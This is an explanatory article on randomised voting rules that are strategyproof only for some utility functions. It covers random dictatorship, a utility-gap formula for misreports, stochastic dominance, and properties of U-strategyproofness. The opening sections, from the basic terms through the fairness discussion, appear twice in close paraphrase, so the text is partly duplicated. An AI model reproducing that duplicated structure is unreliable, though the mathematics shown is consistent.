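# Randomised voting rules that are strategyproof only for some utility functions

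## Voting by lottery: the setting and the basic terms

A randomised voting rule takes the rankings that voters report and assigns each alternative a probability; a lottery with those probabilities then picks the winner. Such rules belong to social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups make decisions from their members' preferences. Interest in them grew in the 1970s, when it became clear that practically every rule without chance gives some voter, in some situation, a reason to report a false ranking. Chance offers a way round that result, but whether a false ranking benefits a voter can then depend on how strongly they prefer one alternative to the next, which a ranking does not record. The same rule may give voters who find their top two alternatives almost equally good a reason to misreport, but give none to voters who care mainly about their favourite.

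Three voters rank three alternatives, a, b and c, from best to worst. Voter 1 ranks them a, b, c; voter 2 ranks them b, c, a; and voter 3 ranks them c, a, b. Each alternative comes first once, second once and last once, so the rankings give no reason to favour any of them. *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (Lederer, 2025) uses this case with a rule that gives each alternative probability 1/3. The list of reported rankings is a *profile*, and the three probabilities, which sum to one, form a *lottery*. A *randomised voting rule* is a function that assigns a lottery to every possible profile, for a fixed number n of voters and m of alternatives, where no ranking contains ties. Researchers also call such a rule a "social decision scheme" or "decision scheme".

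Voting by lottery is much older than the theory about it. *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (Cai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) mentions the Athenians, who chose representatives by lot, and the two Roman consuls, who took turns in the lead each month. The Roman example suggests that a candidate's chance of winning an office can also be read as a share of that office, and many mathematical models treat the two alike.

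### What a voter wants from a lottery

A voter's ranking determines which of two alternatives the voter prefers, but not always which of two lotteries. Suppose a voter who ranks a above b above c can have either b for certain or a fair coin toss between a and c. Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, describe two voters with this ranking who choose differently. The first has utilities 3, 2 and 0 for a, b and c, and prefers b because it is worth 2 and the toss is worth 1.5. The second has utilities 3, 1 and 0, and prefers the toss because it is still worth 1.5 but b is worth only 1.

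The figure of 1.5 is an *expected utility*, the sum of the alternatives' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. In symbols, u(p) = Σ p(x)·u(x), where p is the lottery and the sum runs over all alternatives x. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that anyone whose choices among lotteries meet four consistency conditions chooses as if to maximise expected utility. The utilities represent only those choices. Adding a constant to all of them, or multiplying them all by a positive number, changes none of the choices, so utilities of 70, 50 and 10 describe the same voter as 3, 2 and 0.

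A utility of 3 therefore means nothing by itself, and neither does a difference of 1 between two utilities. But the ratio of one difference to another stays the same under every rescaling. In both sets of numbers, the step from a down to b is half as large as the step from b down to c. This ratio affects which gambles a voter accepts. This voter prefers b to a gamble between a and c until the chance of a reaches 2/3, whereas the voter with utilities 3, 1 and 0 switches to the gamble at 1/3. Utilities can't be compared between people, since each voter's scale is arbitrary. Below, u(1) is a voter's utility for their favourite, u(2) for their second choice, and so on to u(m) for the worst. A *utility gap* is the difference between any two of these.

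How strongly voters prefer one alternative to another can matter a good deal to a group's choice. In *Majority Rule with Lotteries on Alternatives* (Zeckhauser, 1969), the 101 Club must pick one entertainment for all its members. Fifty want football, fifty want ballet and one wants a musical comedy. The football fans find the musical almost as bad as the ballet, and the ballet fans find it little better than football. In pairwise votes the musical beats football and ballet by 51 to 50 each, but a coin toss between football and ballet would beat the musical by 100 to 1. This last result cannot be worked out from the rankings alone. Both camps would submit the same rankings if they found the musical merely dull and the rival entertainment unbearable, but the musical would then beat the coin toss.

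These rules use only the voters' rankings, and voters keep their utilities private. A utility function *fits* a ranking if it gives a higher number to whichever alternative is ranked higher, so many utility functions fit any one ranking. A *misreport* is a reported ranking that differs from the voter's true one. It is *beneficial* if it raises the voter's expected utility when everyone else's ballot is held fixed.

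### Why theorists turned to chance

When a voting rule doesn't use chance, a voter's ranking is enough to tell whether a misreport benefits that voter. Conitzer and Walsh give an example with plurality voting, where the alternative with the most first places wins and ties go to the alternative that comes first alphabetically. Voter 1 puts a first, voter 2 puts b first, and voter 3 truly ranks c above b above a. If voter 3 votes honestly, all three alternatives tie and a wins, which is the worst result for voter 3. If voter 3 puts b first instead, b wins with two votes. Voter 3 gains from this under every utility function that fits the ranking.

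Changing the rule does not solve the problem. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite, in a 1975 paper, independently proved what is now called the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. It covers every rule that elects a single alternative from voters' rankings, without using chance, and that allows at least three alternatives to win under some profile or other. Under any such rule, either one fixed voter always gets their favourite among the possible winners, which makes the rule dictatorial, or some voter at some profile can get a result they prefer by misreporting their ranking. The condition of three possible winners is needed because, in a majority vote between two alternatives, a false ballot can only help the one the voter likes less.

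Conitzer and Walsh argue that voters can do harm by deserting a hopeless third candidate, since the candidate may be hopeless only because everyone expects it. An alternative that most people like can then lose, and the ballots will not show how popular it was. Voters with better information also cast more effective votes, and everyone spends effort on working out how to vote. Lederer adds that theorists usually establish the good properties of a voting rule by assuming that voters report their true rankings, so these guarantees are in doubt if voters do not.

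The 1973 theorem covered only systems "in which chance plays no role", which left out even ordinary voting rules that break ties by lot. Gibbard (1977) argued in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* that one cannot study misreporting under a rule that allows ties without knowing how it breaks them, and that breaking them by lot makes the rule's outcomes lotteries. Gibbard credited the economist Richard Zeckhauser with opening the study of voting over lotteries. The 101 Club paper had put lotteries on the ballot as options to vote for. In a second paper, *Voting Systems, Honest Preferences and Pareto Optimality*, Zeckhauser (1973) looked to chance as a way to get honest ballots. He hoped for a voting system that would do as well as the competitive market, where nobody has a reason to disguise their preferences and the outcome is efficient.

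Zeckhauser concluded that chance can secure honest ballots, but that no system relying on self-interested voting can guarantee a lottery that is both efficient and "nondictatorial". Gibbard pointed out that Zeckhauser uses "nondictatorial" in a special sense. With two voters, an outcome counts as dictatorial if it is one voter's first choice and the other's last. Gibbard's 1977 theorem does not need this condition, but it applies only to ballots that rank the alternatives. It leaves few attractive rules if honest voting must be in a voter's interest for every utility function.

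### Fair rules and decisive rules

Two conditions express fairness. A rule is *anonymous* if the lottery stays the same when voters trade ballots; a committee whose chair has a casting vote violates this condition. A rule is *neutral* if renaming the alternatives changes the lottery only by the same renaming, which rules out alphabetical tie-breaks. A rule that satisfies both conditions must use chance. In *Rolling the Dice*, Brandt (2017) considers two voters and two alternatives, where one voter prefers a and the other prefers b. Suppose a rule without chance elects a. If the voters trade ballots, a must still win by anonymity. But trading ballots has the same effect as exchanging the names a and b, so b must win by neutrality, which is a contradiction.

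Fairness therefore requires some randomness, and the dispute is over how much. When a rule draws lots among several alternatives, luck rather than the voters' preferences settles the final choice. Lederer finds this hardest to defend when the profile has a clear winner. Cai and colleagues note that voters can feel uneasy about rules that give every candidate some chance, including candidates whom most people find unacceptable. The setting matters too. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) gives the example of a small group that votes repeatedly on where to meet. Its members may accept a draw, or even welcome it, because luck evens out over time. Voters electing a country's president don't have that reassurance.

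## Voting by lottery: the setting and the basic terms

A randomised voting rule takes the rankings that voters report and assigns each alternative a probability of winning, and the winner is then drawn at random using those probabilities. Such rules belong to social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn their members' preferences into a decision. Interest in them grew in the 1970s, when it became clear that practically every rule without chance gives some voter, in some situation, a reason to report a false ranking. Using chance can avoid this problem, but whether a false ranking helps a voter can then depend on how strongly they prefer one alternative to another, which a ranking does not record. The same rule may give voters no reason to misreport if they care mainly about their favourite, but give them one if they find their top two almost equally good.

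Three voters rank three alternatives, a, b and c, from best to worst. Voter 1 ranks them a, b, c; voter 2 ranks them b, c, a; voter 3 ranks them c, a, b. Each alternative comes first once, second once and last once, so the rankings give no reason to favour any of them. Lederer (2025), in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, uses this case with a rule that gives each alternative probability 1/3. The list of reported rankings is a *profile*. The three probabilities, which sum to one, form a *lottery*. For a fixed number n of voters and m of alternatives, a *randomised voting rule* is a function that assigns a lottery to every possible profile of rankings without ties. Such a rule is also called a "social decision scheme" or "decision scheme" in the literature.

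The practice is much older than the theory. *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (Cai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) mentions the Athenians, who chose representatives by lot, and the two Roman consuls, who took turns leading in alternate months. The Roman case suggests that a lottery can also be read as giving candidates shares of an office instead of chances of winning it. Many mathematical models treat shares and chances alike.

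### What a voter wants from a lottery

A voter's ranking of the alternatives does not always determine which of two lotteries the voter prefers. Suppose a voter who ranks a above b above c can have either b for certain or a fair coin toss between a and c. Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, show that either option can be better, depending on the voter's utilities. A voter with utilities 3, 2 and 0 for a, b and c should take b, which is worth 2, over the toss, which is worth 1.5 on average. A voter with utilities 3, 1 and 0 should take the toss, which is still worth 1.5, because b is worth only 1.

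The figure of 1.5 is an *expected utility*, the sum of each alternative's utility multiplied by its probability: u(p) = Σ p(x)·u(x), where p is the lottery and the sum runs over all alternatives x. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that anyone whose choices among lotteries meet four consistency conditions chooses as if maximising such a sum. The utilities represent only those choices. Adding a constant to all of them, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change any choice, so utilities of 70, 50 and 10 describe the same voter as 3, 2 and 0.

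A utility of 3 therefore means nothing by itself, and neither does a difference of 1 between two utilities. Rescaling never changes the ratio of one difference to another. In both sets of numbers, the step from a to b is half the step from b to c. This ratio determines which gambles the voter accepts. This voter prefers b to a gamble between a and c until the chance of a reaches 2/3, whereas the voter with utilities 3, 1 and 0 switches to the gamble at 1/3. The numbers also can't be compared between people, since each voter's scale is arbitrary. We write u(1) for a voter's utility for their favourite, u(2) for their second choice, and so on down to u(m) for the worst. A *utility gap* is the difference between any two of these.

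The sizes of the gaps in utility between alternatives can matter a good deal to a group. Zeckhauser (1969), in *Majority Rule with Lotteries on Alternatives*, imagined a 101 Club that must pick one entertainment for all its members. Fifty want football, fifty want ballet and one wants a musical comedy. Both the football and ballet fans find the musical only slightly better than the other camp's choice. In pairwise votes the musical beats both football and ballet by 51 to 50, but a coin toss between football and ballet would beat the musical by 100 to 1. This result can't be predicted from the rankings alone. If both camps found the musical merely dull and the rival entertainment unbearable, they would submit the same rankings, but the toss would lose.

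A randomised voting rule, as defined above, uses only the voters' rankings. Voters also have utilities, which they keep private. A utility function *fits* a ranking if it assigns higher numbers to higher-ranked alternatives, and many utility functions fit any one ranking. A *misreport* is a reported ranking that differs from the voter's true one. It *benefits* the voter if it raises their expected utility while everyone else's ballot stays the same.

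### Why theorists turned to chance

When a voting rule involves no chance, a voter's ranking of the alternatives is enough to tell whether a misreport benefits that voter. Conitzer and Walsh give an example with plurality voting, where the alternative with the most first places wins and ties are broken alphabetically. Voter 1 puts a first, voter 2 puts b first, and voter 3 truly ranks c above b above a. If voter 3 votes honestly, the three alternatives tie and a wins, which is voter 3's last choice. If voter 3 puts b first instead, b wins with two votes, and voter 3 is better off under every utility function that fits the ranking.

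Switching to another rule does not solve the problem. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved what is now called the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. It applies to any rule that elects a single alternative from voters' rankings, without using chance, and under which each of at least three alternatives wins at some profile. Such a rule is either dictatorial, meaning that one fixed voter always gets their favourite among the possible winners, or there is some profile at which some voter can gain by misreporting their ranking. The condition about three possible winners is necessary because, in a majority vote between two alternatives, a false ballot can only help the one the voter likes less.

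Misreporting can do harm even when it seems sensible, as when voters desert a hopeless third candidate. Conitzer and Walsh point out that the candidate may be hopeless only because everyone expects it. An alternative that most people like can lose this way, and the ballots will not show afterwards how popular it was. Voters with better information also cast more effective votes, and everyone wastes effort working out how to vote. Lederer adds that theorists usually prove the good properties of a voting rule by assuming that voters report their true rankings, so the guarantees are in doubt when they don't.

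The theorem of 1973 covered only systems "in which chance plays no role", which excludes even ordinary voting rules if they break ties by lot. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, argued that one cannot study misreports under a rule that allows ties without knowing how it breaks them, and a rule that breaks them by lot has lotteries as its outcomes. Gibbard credited the economist Richard Zeckhauser with opening the study of voting over lotteries. The 101 Club had lotteries on the ballot as options, whereas Zeckhauser (1973), in *Voting Systems, Honest Preferences and Pareto Optimality*, considered chance as a way to get honest ballots. Zeckhauser hoped to find a voting system that did as well as the competitive market, where nobody has a reason to disguise their preferences and the outcome is still efficient.

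Voting rules that use chance can secure honest ballots, but Zeckhauser concluded that no system relying on self-interested voting can guarantee a lottery that is both efficient and "nondictatorial". Gibbard pointed out that the second term has a special sense here. With two voters, an outcome counts as dictatorial if it is one voter's first choice and the other's last. Gibbard's 1977 theorem does not need this condition, though it applies only to ballots that rank the alternatives. It shows that few attractive rules make honesty the best policy for every utility function.

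### Fair rules and decisive rules

Two conditions express fairness. A rule is *anonymous* if the lottery stays the same when voters trade ballots. A committee whose chair has a casting vote violates this condition. A rule is *neutral* if renaming the alternatives changes the lottery only by the same renaming, so a neutral rule cannot break ties alphabetically. Together, the two conditions force a rule to use chance. Brandt (2017), in *Rolling the Dice*, considers two voters and two alternatives, where one voter prefers a and the other prefers b. Suppose a rule without chance elects a. If the voters trade ballots, a must still win by anonymity. But the new profile is also the old one with the names a and b exchanged, so b must win by neutrality.

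Fairness therefore requires some randomness, and the dispute is over how much. When a rule draws lots among several alternatives, chance rather than the voters' preferences decides the final choice. Lederer finds this hardest to defend when the profile has a clear winner. Cai and colleagues note that voters can feel uneasy about rules that may give every candidate some chance of winning, including candidates most people find unacceptable. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) suggests that a small group voting repeatedly on where to hold its next meeting may accept or even welcome a draw. A country electing a president probably would not.

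Theorists call a rule *decisive* if it uses chance only when there is no clear winner. They disagree about what makes a winner clear, and the main candidates are these:

| Condition | What the rule must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Elect with probability 1 an alternative that every voter ranks first | All ten voters put a first, so a wins for certain |
| k-unanimity | Elect with probability 1 an alternative that all but at most k voters rank first | With ten voters and k = 2, eight first places are enough |
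| Condorcet-consistency | Elect the Condorcet winner with probability 1 whenever there is one | The 101 Club gets its musical |
| Ex post efficiency | Give probability 0 to an alternative if all voters prefer some other one to it | Every voter ranks a above b, so b cannot win |

A *Condorcet winner* is an alternative that beats every other in a pairwise majority vote, as the musical does. Some profiles have none. In the three-voter profile at the start, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by two votes to one.

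Unanimity is k-unanimity with k = 0, and it also follows from ex post efficiency. No rule can meet k-unanimity once k reaches half the number of voters. With four voters and k = 2, for example, two alternatives could each have the two first places they need, and both would have to win for certain. Below that limit, Condorcet-consistency implies k-unanimity, because an alternative that more than half the voters rank first beats all others in pairwise votes. It is also much stronger than k-unanimity, since the musical is the Condorcet winner even though only one voter ranks it first. Ex post efficiency instead restricts chance by giving zero probability to any alternative if every voter prefers the same other alternative to it.

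The 101 Club example suggests that voters do not always want a decisive rule. A Condorcet-consistent rule must elect the musical, but 100 of the 101 members would rather toss a coin between the other two entertainments. Zeckhauser showed that the coin toss can also be outvoted. The lover of musicals prefers one of the other two entertainments to the other, so that one beats the toss by 51 to 50. It then loses to the musical by the same margin.

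### The uniform random dictatorship

One rule serves as the benchmark for all the others. The *uniform random dictatorship*, RD for short, draws one voter at random, all equally likely, and elects that voter's favourite. Gibbard describes it as drawing a ballot from a hat. The probability of an alternative x is its share of first places:

RD(x) = (number of voters who rank x first) / n

For the three voters at the start, this gives each alternative probability 1/3. For the 101 Club, it gives football and ballet probability 50/101 each and the musical 1/101.

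No misreport under RD ever pays, and the proof takes two lines:

- A misreport that keeps the voter's favourite on top leaves the lottery unchanged.
- A misreport that puts some other alternative x on top moves probability 1/n from the favourite to x, so expected utility changes by (u(x) − u(1))/n, which is negative.

The argument, which Zeckhauser gave in 1973, uses only the fact that the voter likes x less than their favourite. The size of the gap affects only how much the voter loses. This makes the rule *SD-strategyproof*, meaning that no voter can gain by misreporting under any utility function that fits their true ranking. SD stands for stochastic dominance, a way of comparing lotteries from rankings alone. The result also doesn't depend on which rankings the voters are likely to hold. *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (2026)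 notes that random dictatorships stay unanimous and strategyproof on any domain of preferences.

RD is also anonymous and neutral, and it is ex post efficient because only somebody's favourite can win. Its weakness is that an alternative can win even if very few voters rank it first. If nine voters out of ten put a first and the tenth puts b first, b still wins one time in ten, so RD fails k-unanimity for every k above zero. It also fails Condorcet-consistency, and not only in rare cases. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* cites strong evidence that most political elections have a Condorcet winner, while RD spreads its probability over all the alternatives in almost all elections.

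RD can also produce a lottery that every voter likes less than a certain alternative, as in an example from Zeckhauser. Voter 1 has utilities 1, 0.9 and 0 for A, B and C; voter 2 has 0, 0.9 and 1. RD tosses a coin between A and C, which is worth 0.5 to each voter, while B for certain would be worth 0.9 to each. Ex post efficiency allows this because it applies only to the alternative that wins, and neither A nor C is worse than B for both voters. Gibbard listed the ballot in the hat among the "unattractive examples" of rules that reward honesty.

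Zeckhauser attributed the strategyproofness of RD to a single feature: when a voter switches from A to B, C's chance of winning does not change. Rules that elect a near-unanimous favourite with certainty lack this feature. Under such a rule, the vote that makes the favourite certain to win also removes every other alternative's chance, including that of the voter's least preferred alternative. A voter who strongly dislikes that alternative may cast the vote just to rule it out.

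## How utility gaps decide whether a misreport pays

A voter considering a misreport compares two lotteries, one produced by their true ranking and the other by the false one, with everyone else's ballots held fixed. The voter gains from misreporting if the false ranking's lottery has the higher expected utility. A short formula shows how this depends on the voter's utility gaps.

### The gap formula

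Let x₁, …, x_m be the alternatives in the voter's true order of preference, from best to worst. Let p be the lottery that results from an honest ballot and q the lottery from the misreport. For each j, let P_j = p(x₁) + … + p(x_j) be the probability under p that one of the voter's top j alternatives wins, and let Q_j be the same probability under q. "Top" refers to the true ranking in both cases, because the voter's utility from the winner does not depend on the ballot.

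Expected utility adds up like a staircase. The voter gets at least u(m) whatever happens. If the winner is among the top m−1 alternatives, which has probability P_{m−1}, the voter also gets the step from u(m) to u(m−1). If the winner is among the top m−2, the next step comes on top of that, and so on up to the favourite. Adding the steps gives

u(p) = u(m) + Σ (u(j) − u(j+1)) × P_j,

where j runs from 1 to m−1. Take a voter with utilities 3, 2 and 0 who faces a lottery with probability 1/3 for each alternative. The gaps are 1 and 2, and the chances of getting one of the top one and top two alternatives are 1/3 and 2/3. The formula gives 0 + 1 × 1/3 + 2 × 2/3 = 5/3, which is also the plain average of 3, 2 and 0.

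The same expression holds for q with Q_j in place of P_j. Subtracting one from the other removes u(m):

u(p) − u(q) = Σ (u(j) − u(j+1)) × (P_j − Q_j).

Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2016) write out an equivalent sum in one of the proofs in *Proving the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness via SMT Solving*. Each term is a utility gap multiplied by a difference in probability, and if the total is negative, the misreport benefits the voter. The gaps come from the voter's preferences and are always positive, because rankings contain no ties. The probability differences depend on the voting rule and the other ballots, and can have either sign.

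Rescaling the utilities multiplies every gap by the same factor, so it doesn't change the sign of the total. With three alternatives, the only relevant feature of a voter's utilities is therefore the ratio of the upper gap u(1) − u(2) to the lower gap u(2) − u(3).

### When the ranking is enough

Under a rule that doesn't use chance, every P_j and Q_j is either 0 or 1. Suppose an honest ballot elects the voter's fourth choice and a misreport elects the second. Then P_j − Q_j is −1 for j = 2 and j = 3, and zero for every other j. The total is −(u(2) − u(4)), which is negative for every utility function that fits the ranking. In general, a misreport that elects someone the voter ranks higher only changes some 0s to 1s, and one that elects someone ranked lower only changes some 1s to 0s, so the nonzero terms all have the same sign. This is why, under plurality with alphabetical tie-breaks, a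 voter who abandons a favourite who cannot win gains whatever their utilities are.

Lotteries don't have this property, because a misreport can raise one of these chances and lower another. But the ranking is still enough to tell that the misreport cannot benefit the voter if every P_j is at least as large as the corresponding Q_j, because then no term of the sum is negative. Economists then say that p *stochastically dominates* q for the voter. In *Partial Strategyproofness*, Mennle and Seuken (2014) state the condition for the problem of assigning objects to people: for every k, the chance of getting one of the top k choices is at least as high under p as under q.

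Conversely, if even one P_j is smaller than its Q_j, the misreport raises the voter's expected utility under some utility function that fits the ranking. Suppose P_j falls short by ε, and the voter has a utility gap of 1 between x_j and x_{j+1} and a tiny gap δ between all other neighbours. The term for j then contributes −ε to the sum. Each of the other m−2 terms contributes at most δ, since two probabilities never differ by more than 1, so the total is negative when δ is small enough. Gibbard used the same device in the 1977 paper, with utilities close to 1 for everything above a certain line and close to 0 for everything below it.

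A rule is therefore SD-strategyproof exactly when P_j is at least Q_j for every j, profile, voter and misreport. RD satisfies this condition, since a voter who doesn't report their true favourite only moves probability from it to an alternative they rank lower. The equivalence holds whatever the voters are ranking, and *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* uses it for voters who rank sets of alternatives.

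Dominance leaves many pairs of lotteries uncompared; *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains* (2023) describes it as transitive but not complete. Brandl and colleagues give an example for a voter who ranks a above b above c. A lottery with probability 2/3 for a and 1/3 for c dominates an even draw among all three alternatives, but neither that lottery nor b for certain dominates the other. Compared with b for certain, the lottery raises the chance of a by 2/3 and lowers the chance of getting a or b by 1/3. By the formula, the voter therefore prefers the lottery if the utility gap between b and c is less than twice the gap between a and b.

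SD-strategyproofness requires that no voter can gain by misreporting, even one whose utilities have one huge gap and otherwise tiny ones. Brandl and colleagues object that a rule may then fail because of "a contrived and highly unlikely utility representation". This objection is stronger for some of these voters than for others. It is hard to imagine a voter who is nearly indifferent among the top seven of twelve candidates and also among the other five. But a voter whose huge gap lies just above last place mainly wants to keep one candidate out, and such voters are common in elections.

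### A misreport that pays for some voters only

Lederer illustrates the role of the gaps with the three voters from the start, who rank the alternatives a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. The rule gives each alternative probability 1/3. If voter 1 swaps a and b on the ballot, b is first on two of the three ballots, and the rule elects b for certain.

| Chance of getting | Honest ballot | Misreport | Difference |
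|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/3 | 0 | +1/3 |
| a or b | 2/3 | 1 | −1/3 |

By misreporting, voter 1 gives up a one-in-three chance of their favourite and escapes a one-in-three chance of their last choice. The formula gives

u(p) − u(q) = 1/3 × (u(1) − u(2)) − 1/3 × (u(2) − u(3)),

so honesty is best exactly when u(1) − u(2) ≥ u(2) − u(3). Lederer tries three utility functions, all of which fit the ranking a, b, c:

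| Utilities of a, b, c | Upper gap | Lower gap | Honest ballot is worth | Misreport is worth | Does the misreport pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No, the two are equal |
| 3, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 4/3 | 1 | No |
| 3, 2, 0 | 1 | 2 | 5/3 | 2 | Yes |

If voter 1's true ranking is instead b, a, c, they have no incentive to report a, b, c. An honest ballot elects their favourite, b, for certain, and the misreport would replace that outcome with the even draw.

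The threshold depends on the probabilities in the honest lottery. Whenever a misreport makes the voter's second choice win for certain, honesty is best exactly when

p(x₁) × (u(1) − u(2)) ≥ Σ p(x_j) × (u(2) − u(j)),

where the sum runs over the alternatives the voter ranks third or lower. The left side is what the voter stands to lose by giving up on the favourite, and the right side is what they gain by ruling out everything worse than the second choice. If the honest lottery gave a only 1/5 and c 2/5, the upper gap would have to be at least twice the lower one. A voter whose favourite has little chance of winning therefore needs a very strong preference for it to stay honest.

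### Strategyproofness for a chosen set of utility functions

Since the example rule tempts some voters and not others, it makes sense to ask for which voters a rule is safe. Lederer's definition does this by fixing a set U of utility functions in advance. A randomised voting rule f is *U-strategyproof* if

u(f(R)) ≥ u(f(R′))

for every voter i, every two profiles R and R′ that differ only in voter i's ranking, and every utility function u in U that fits voter i's ranking in R. Here f(R) is the lottery that the rule assigns to the profile R. If U contains every utility function, this is SD-strategyproofness. As U shrinks the condition gets weaker, and if U is empty every rule meets it.

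The definition does not cover voters with utility functions outside U, who may still take part and may gain by misreporting. For voters inside U, its guarantee is strong because it covers every profile, including those in which only a very well-informed voter would spot the right misreport. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) points out that such definitions assume a voter knows all the other ballots, and defends this as a cautious assumption, since nobody can foresee how much a voter will know.

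Each possible misreport gives one linear inequality on the gaps, which requires the sum in the gap formula to be non-negative. With three voters and three alternatives, there are 216 profiles, and each voter has five possible misreports at each profile, which makes 3,240 inequalities. Many of them always hold or repeat others. The utility functions that satisfy every inequality for their ranking form the largest set U for which the rule is U-strategyproof. This set is unique because the definition applies to each utility function separately, so a rule that satisfies it for two sets also satisfies it for their union.

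With three alternatives, the inequalities for a given ranking restrict the ratio of the upper gap to the lower gap to a certain range. Lederer's example requires this ratio to be at least 1. If a misreport replaced a certain win for the voter's second choice with an even draw among all three, the ratio would have to be at most 1, because voters who care mostly about their favourite would gain from the draw. A rule that allowed both misreports would be strategyproof only for voters whose two gaps are equal.

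### Four consequences

Lederer proves four general facts about U-strategyproofness, all of which follow from the way expected utilities add up.

For neutral rules, one can always take U to be *symmetric*, meaning that it stays the same when the alternatives are renamed. Suppose a neutral rule is U-strategyproof, but a voter gains by a misreport under a utility function u′ obtained from some u in U by renaming. If the renaming is reversed in both the honest and the misreported profiles, neutrality ensures that the lotteries are renamed in the same way. A voter with utility function u then gains exactly as much by the corresponding misreport, which contradicts U-strategyproofness. For example, a neutral rule that is strategyproof for voters with utilities 3, 1 and 0 for a, b and c is also strategyproof for voters with utilities 3, 1 and 0 for b, c and a.

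For each ranking, the largest set of utility functions for which a rule is safe is convex. If the rule is safe for two utility functions u₁ and u₂ that fit the same ranking, it is also safe for any mixture λu₁ + (1−λ)u₂ with λ between 0 and 1. This is because a voter with the mixed function would gain from a misreport the same mixture of what voters with u₁ and u₂ would gain, and neither of those gains is positive. For example, a rule that is safe for utilities 3, 1, 0 and for 3, 2, 0 is safe for 3, t, 0 with any t between 1 and 2. To cover a large region, it is therefore enough to check its corners. The restriction to a single ranking matters because an equal mixture of utilities 2, 1, 0 and 0, 1, 2 for a, b, c gives 1, 1, 1, which fits no ranking.

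These two facts limit what a planner can do with knowledge about particular alternatives. Lederer argued in 2021 that not all utility functions are plausible. For example, when a representative body votes on budget proposals, similar proposals should have similar utilities. Suppose there are three budgets, of which a and b are nearly alike. Members who like both have a small upper gap and a large lower gap, and members who dislike both have the reverse. If a neutral rule is safe for all of these members, renaming the budgets shows that it is safe for both patterns under every ranking. By convexity it is then also safe for everything in between, which is nearly every utility function. Knowing which budgets are alike therefore hardly widens the choice among neutral rules. A planner gains much more from knowledge about ranks, such as that voters care far more about getting their favourite than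 about anything else.

Lederer also suggested that a planner with no such knowledge could choose a rule with a large set U, since most voters would then have no reason to misreport. That depends on the voters' actual utility functions. U can contain most conceivable utility functions and still exclude those of most voters, for instance if nearly everyone finds the two leading candidates about equally good.

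Third, if f and g are both U-strategyproof, so is the rule that uses f with probability λ and g with probability 1−λ. A voter who gains by a misreport under the mixture must gain by it under f or under g. Brandt, Lederer and Romen give this argument for SD-strategyproofness in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* (2022), and it also works for a smaller set U. RD is such a mixture, with weight 1/n on each of the n rules that make one voter a dictator. More generally, averaging a U-strategyproof rule over all permutations of the voters produces an anonymous rule that is still U-strategyproof.

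Mixing can also make a rule safer than one of its parts. Suppose that in Lederer's example the rule gives way to RD with probability λ. The honest lottery is still 1/3 for each alternative, because RD gives the same lottery at that profile. But after the misreport b now wins with probability 1 − λ/3 instead of 1, and c wins with probability λ/3. By the gap formula, honesty is best for voter 1 exactly when

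u(1) − u(2) ≥ (1 − λ) × (u(2) − u(3)).

At λ = 1/2, the voter with utilities 3, 2 and 0 no longer gains from misreporting, because both ballots give an expected utility of 5/3. But an alternative that two of the three voters put first loses one time in six. At λ = 1, only RD is left, so no voter gains from this misreport, but such an alternative loses one time in three.

Voters with the same true ranking cannot gain by misreporting together under a U-strategyproof rule, as long as their utility functions lie in U. To prove this, we can switch their ballots from true to false one at a time. Each voter's ballot is honest until it is switched, so by U-strategyproofness the switch cannot raise expected utility under any function in U that fits the shared ranking. All the switches together therefore cannot raise it either. This argument works for each such function separately, so the voters don't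 need to share a utility function.

Groups whose members rank the alternatives differently can still gain by misreporting together. In Zeckhauser's two-voter example, RD tosses a coin between A and C. Neither voter can gain by misreporting alone, but both would be better off if both reported B as their favourite.

### One utility function and its renamings

The smallest symmetric sets consist of a single utility function and every function obtained from it by renaming the alternatives. For three alternatives with utilities of 3, 1 and 0, the set has six members, one for each ranking. For m alternatives it has m! members, and each ranking is still paired with exactly one list of gaps. Lederer writes u^Π for such a set, where Π stands for all the renamings, and calls strategyproofness for it the weakest non-trivial form for a symmetric set. Strategyproofness for a single utility function without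 its renamings would be weaker still, but it would protect only voters with one particular ranking.

The smallest non-empty symmetric sets each consist of one utility function and all its renamings. Such a set is a far-fetched description of an electorate, since everyone's preference for their favourite over their second choice would have to be equally strong relative to their other gaps. But these sets are useful for proving impossibility results. Every non-empty symmetric set contains one of them, so if no rule of a certain kind is strategyproof for any of these smallest sets, no rule of that kind is strategyproof for any non-empty symmetric set. A positive result is better the larger the set it covers.

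### A rule that no restriction can rescue

Restricting the utility functions cannot make a rule strategyproof if some misreport pays whatever the gaps between utilities are. Plurality allows such a misreport even when it breaks ties by lot. Suppose there are three alternatives and five voters, whose favourites are a, b, b, c and c, and each tied alternative has an equal chance of winning. The voter who puts a first ranks b second and c third. If this voter votes honestly, b and c tie, and each wins with probability 1/2. If the voter puts b first instead, b wins for certain, which the voter prefers however small the gap between b and c is.

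The chance of getting a is zero either way, so P₁ = Q₁ = 0. The chance of getting a or b rises from 1/2 to 1. The gap formula then gives

u(p) − u(q) = −1/2 × (u(2) − u(3)),

which is negative for every utility function that fits the ranking. The size of the upper gap makes no difference, since a has no chance of winning in either case. Because the rule is neutral, voters with any other ranking face the same temptation at a renamed profile. The largest set U for which this rule is U-strategyproof is therefore the empty set.

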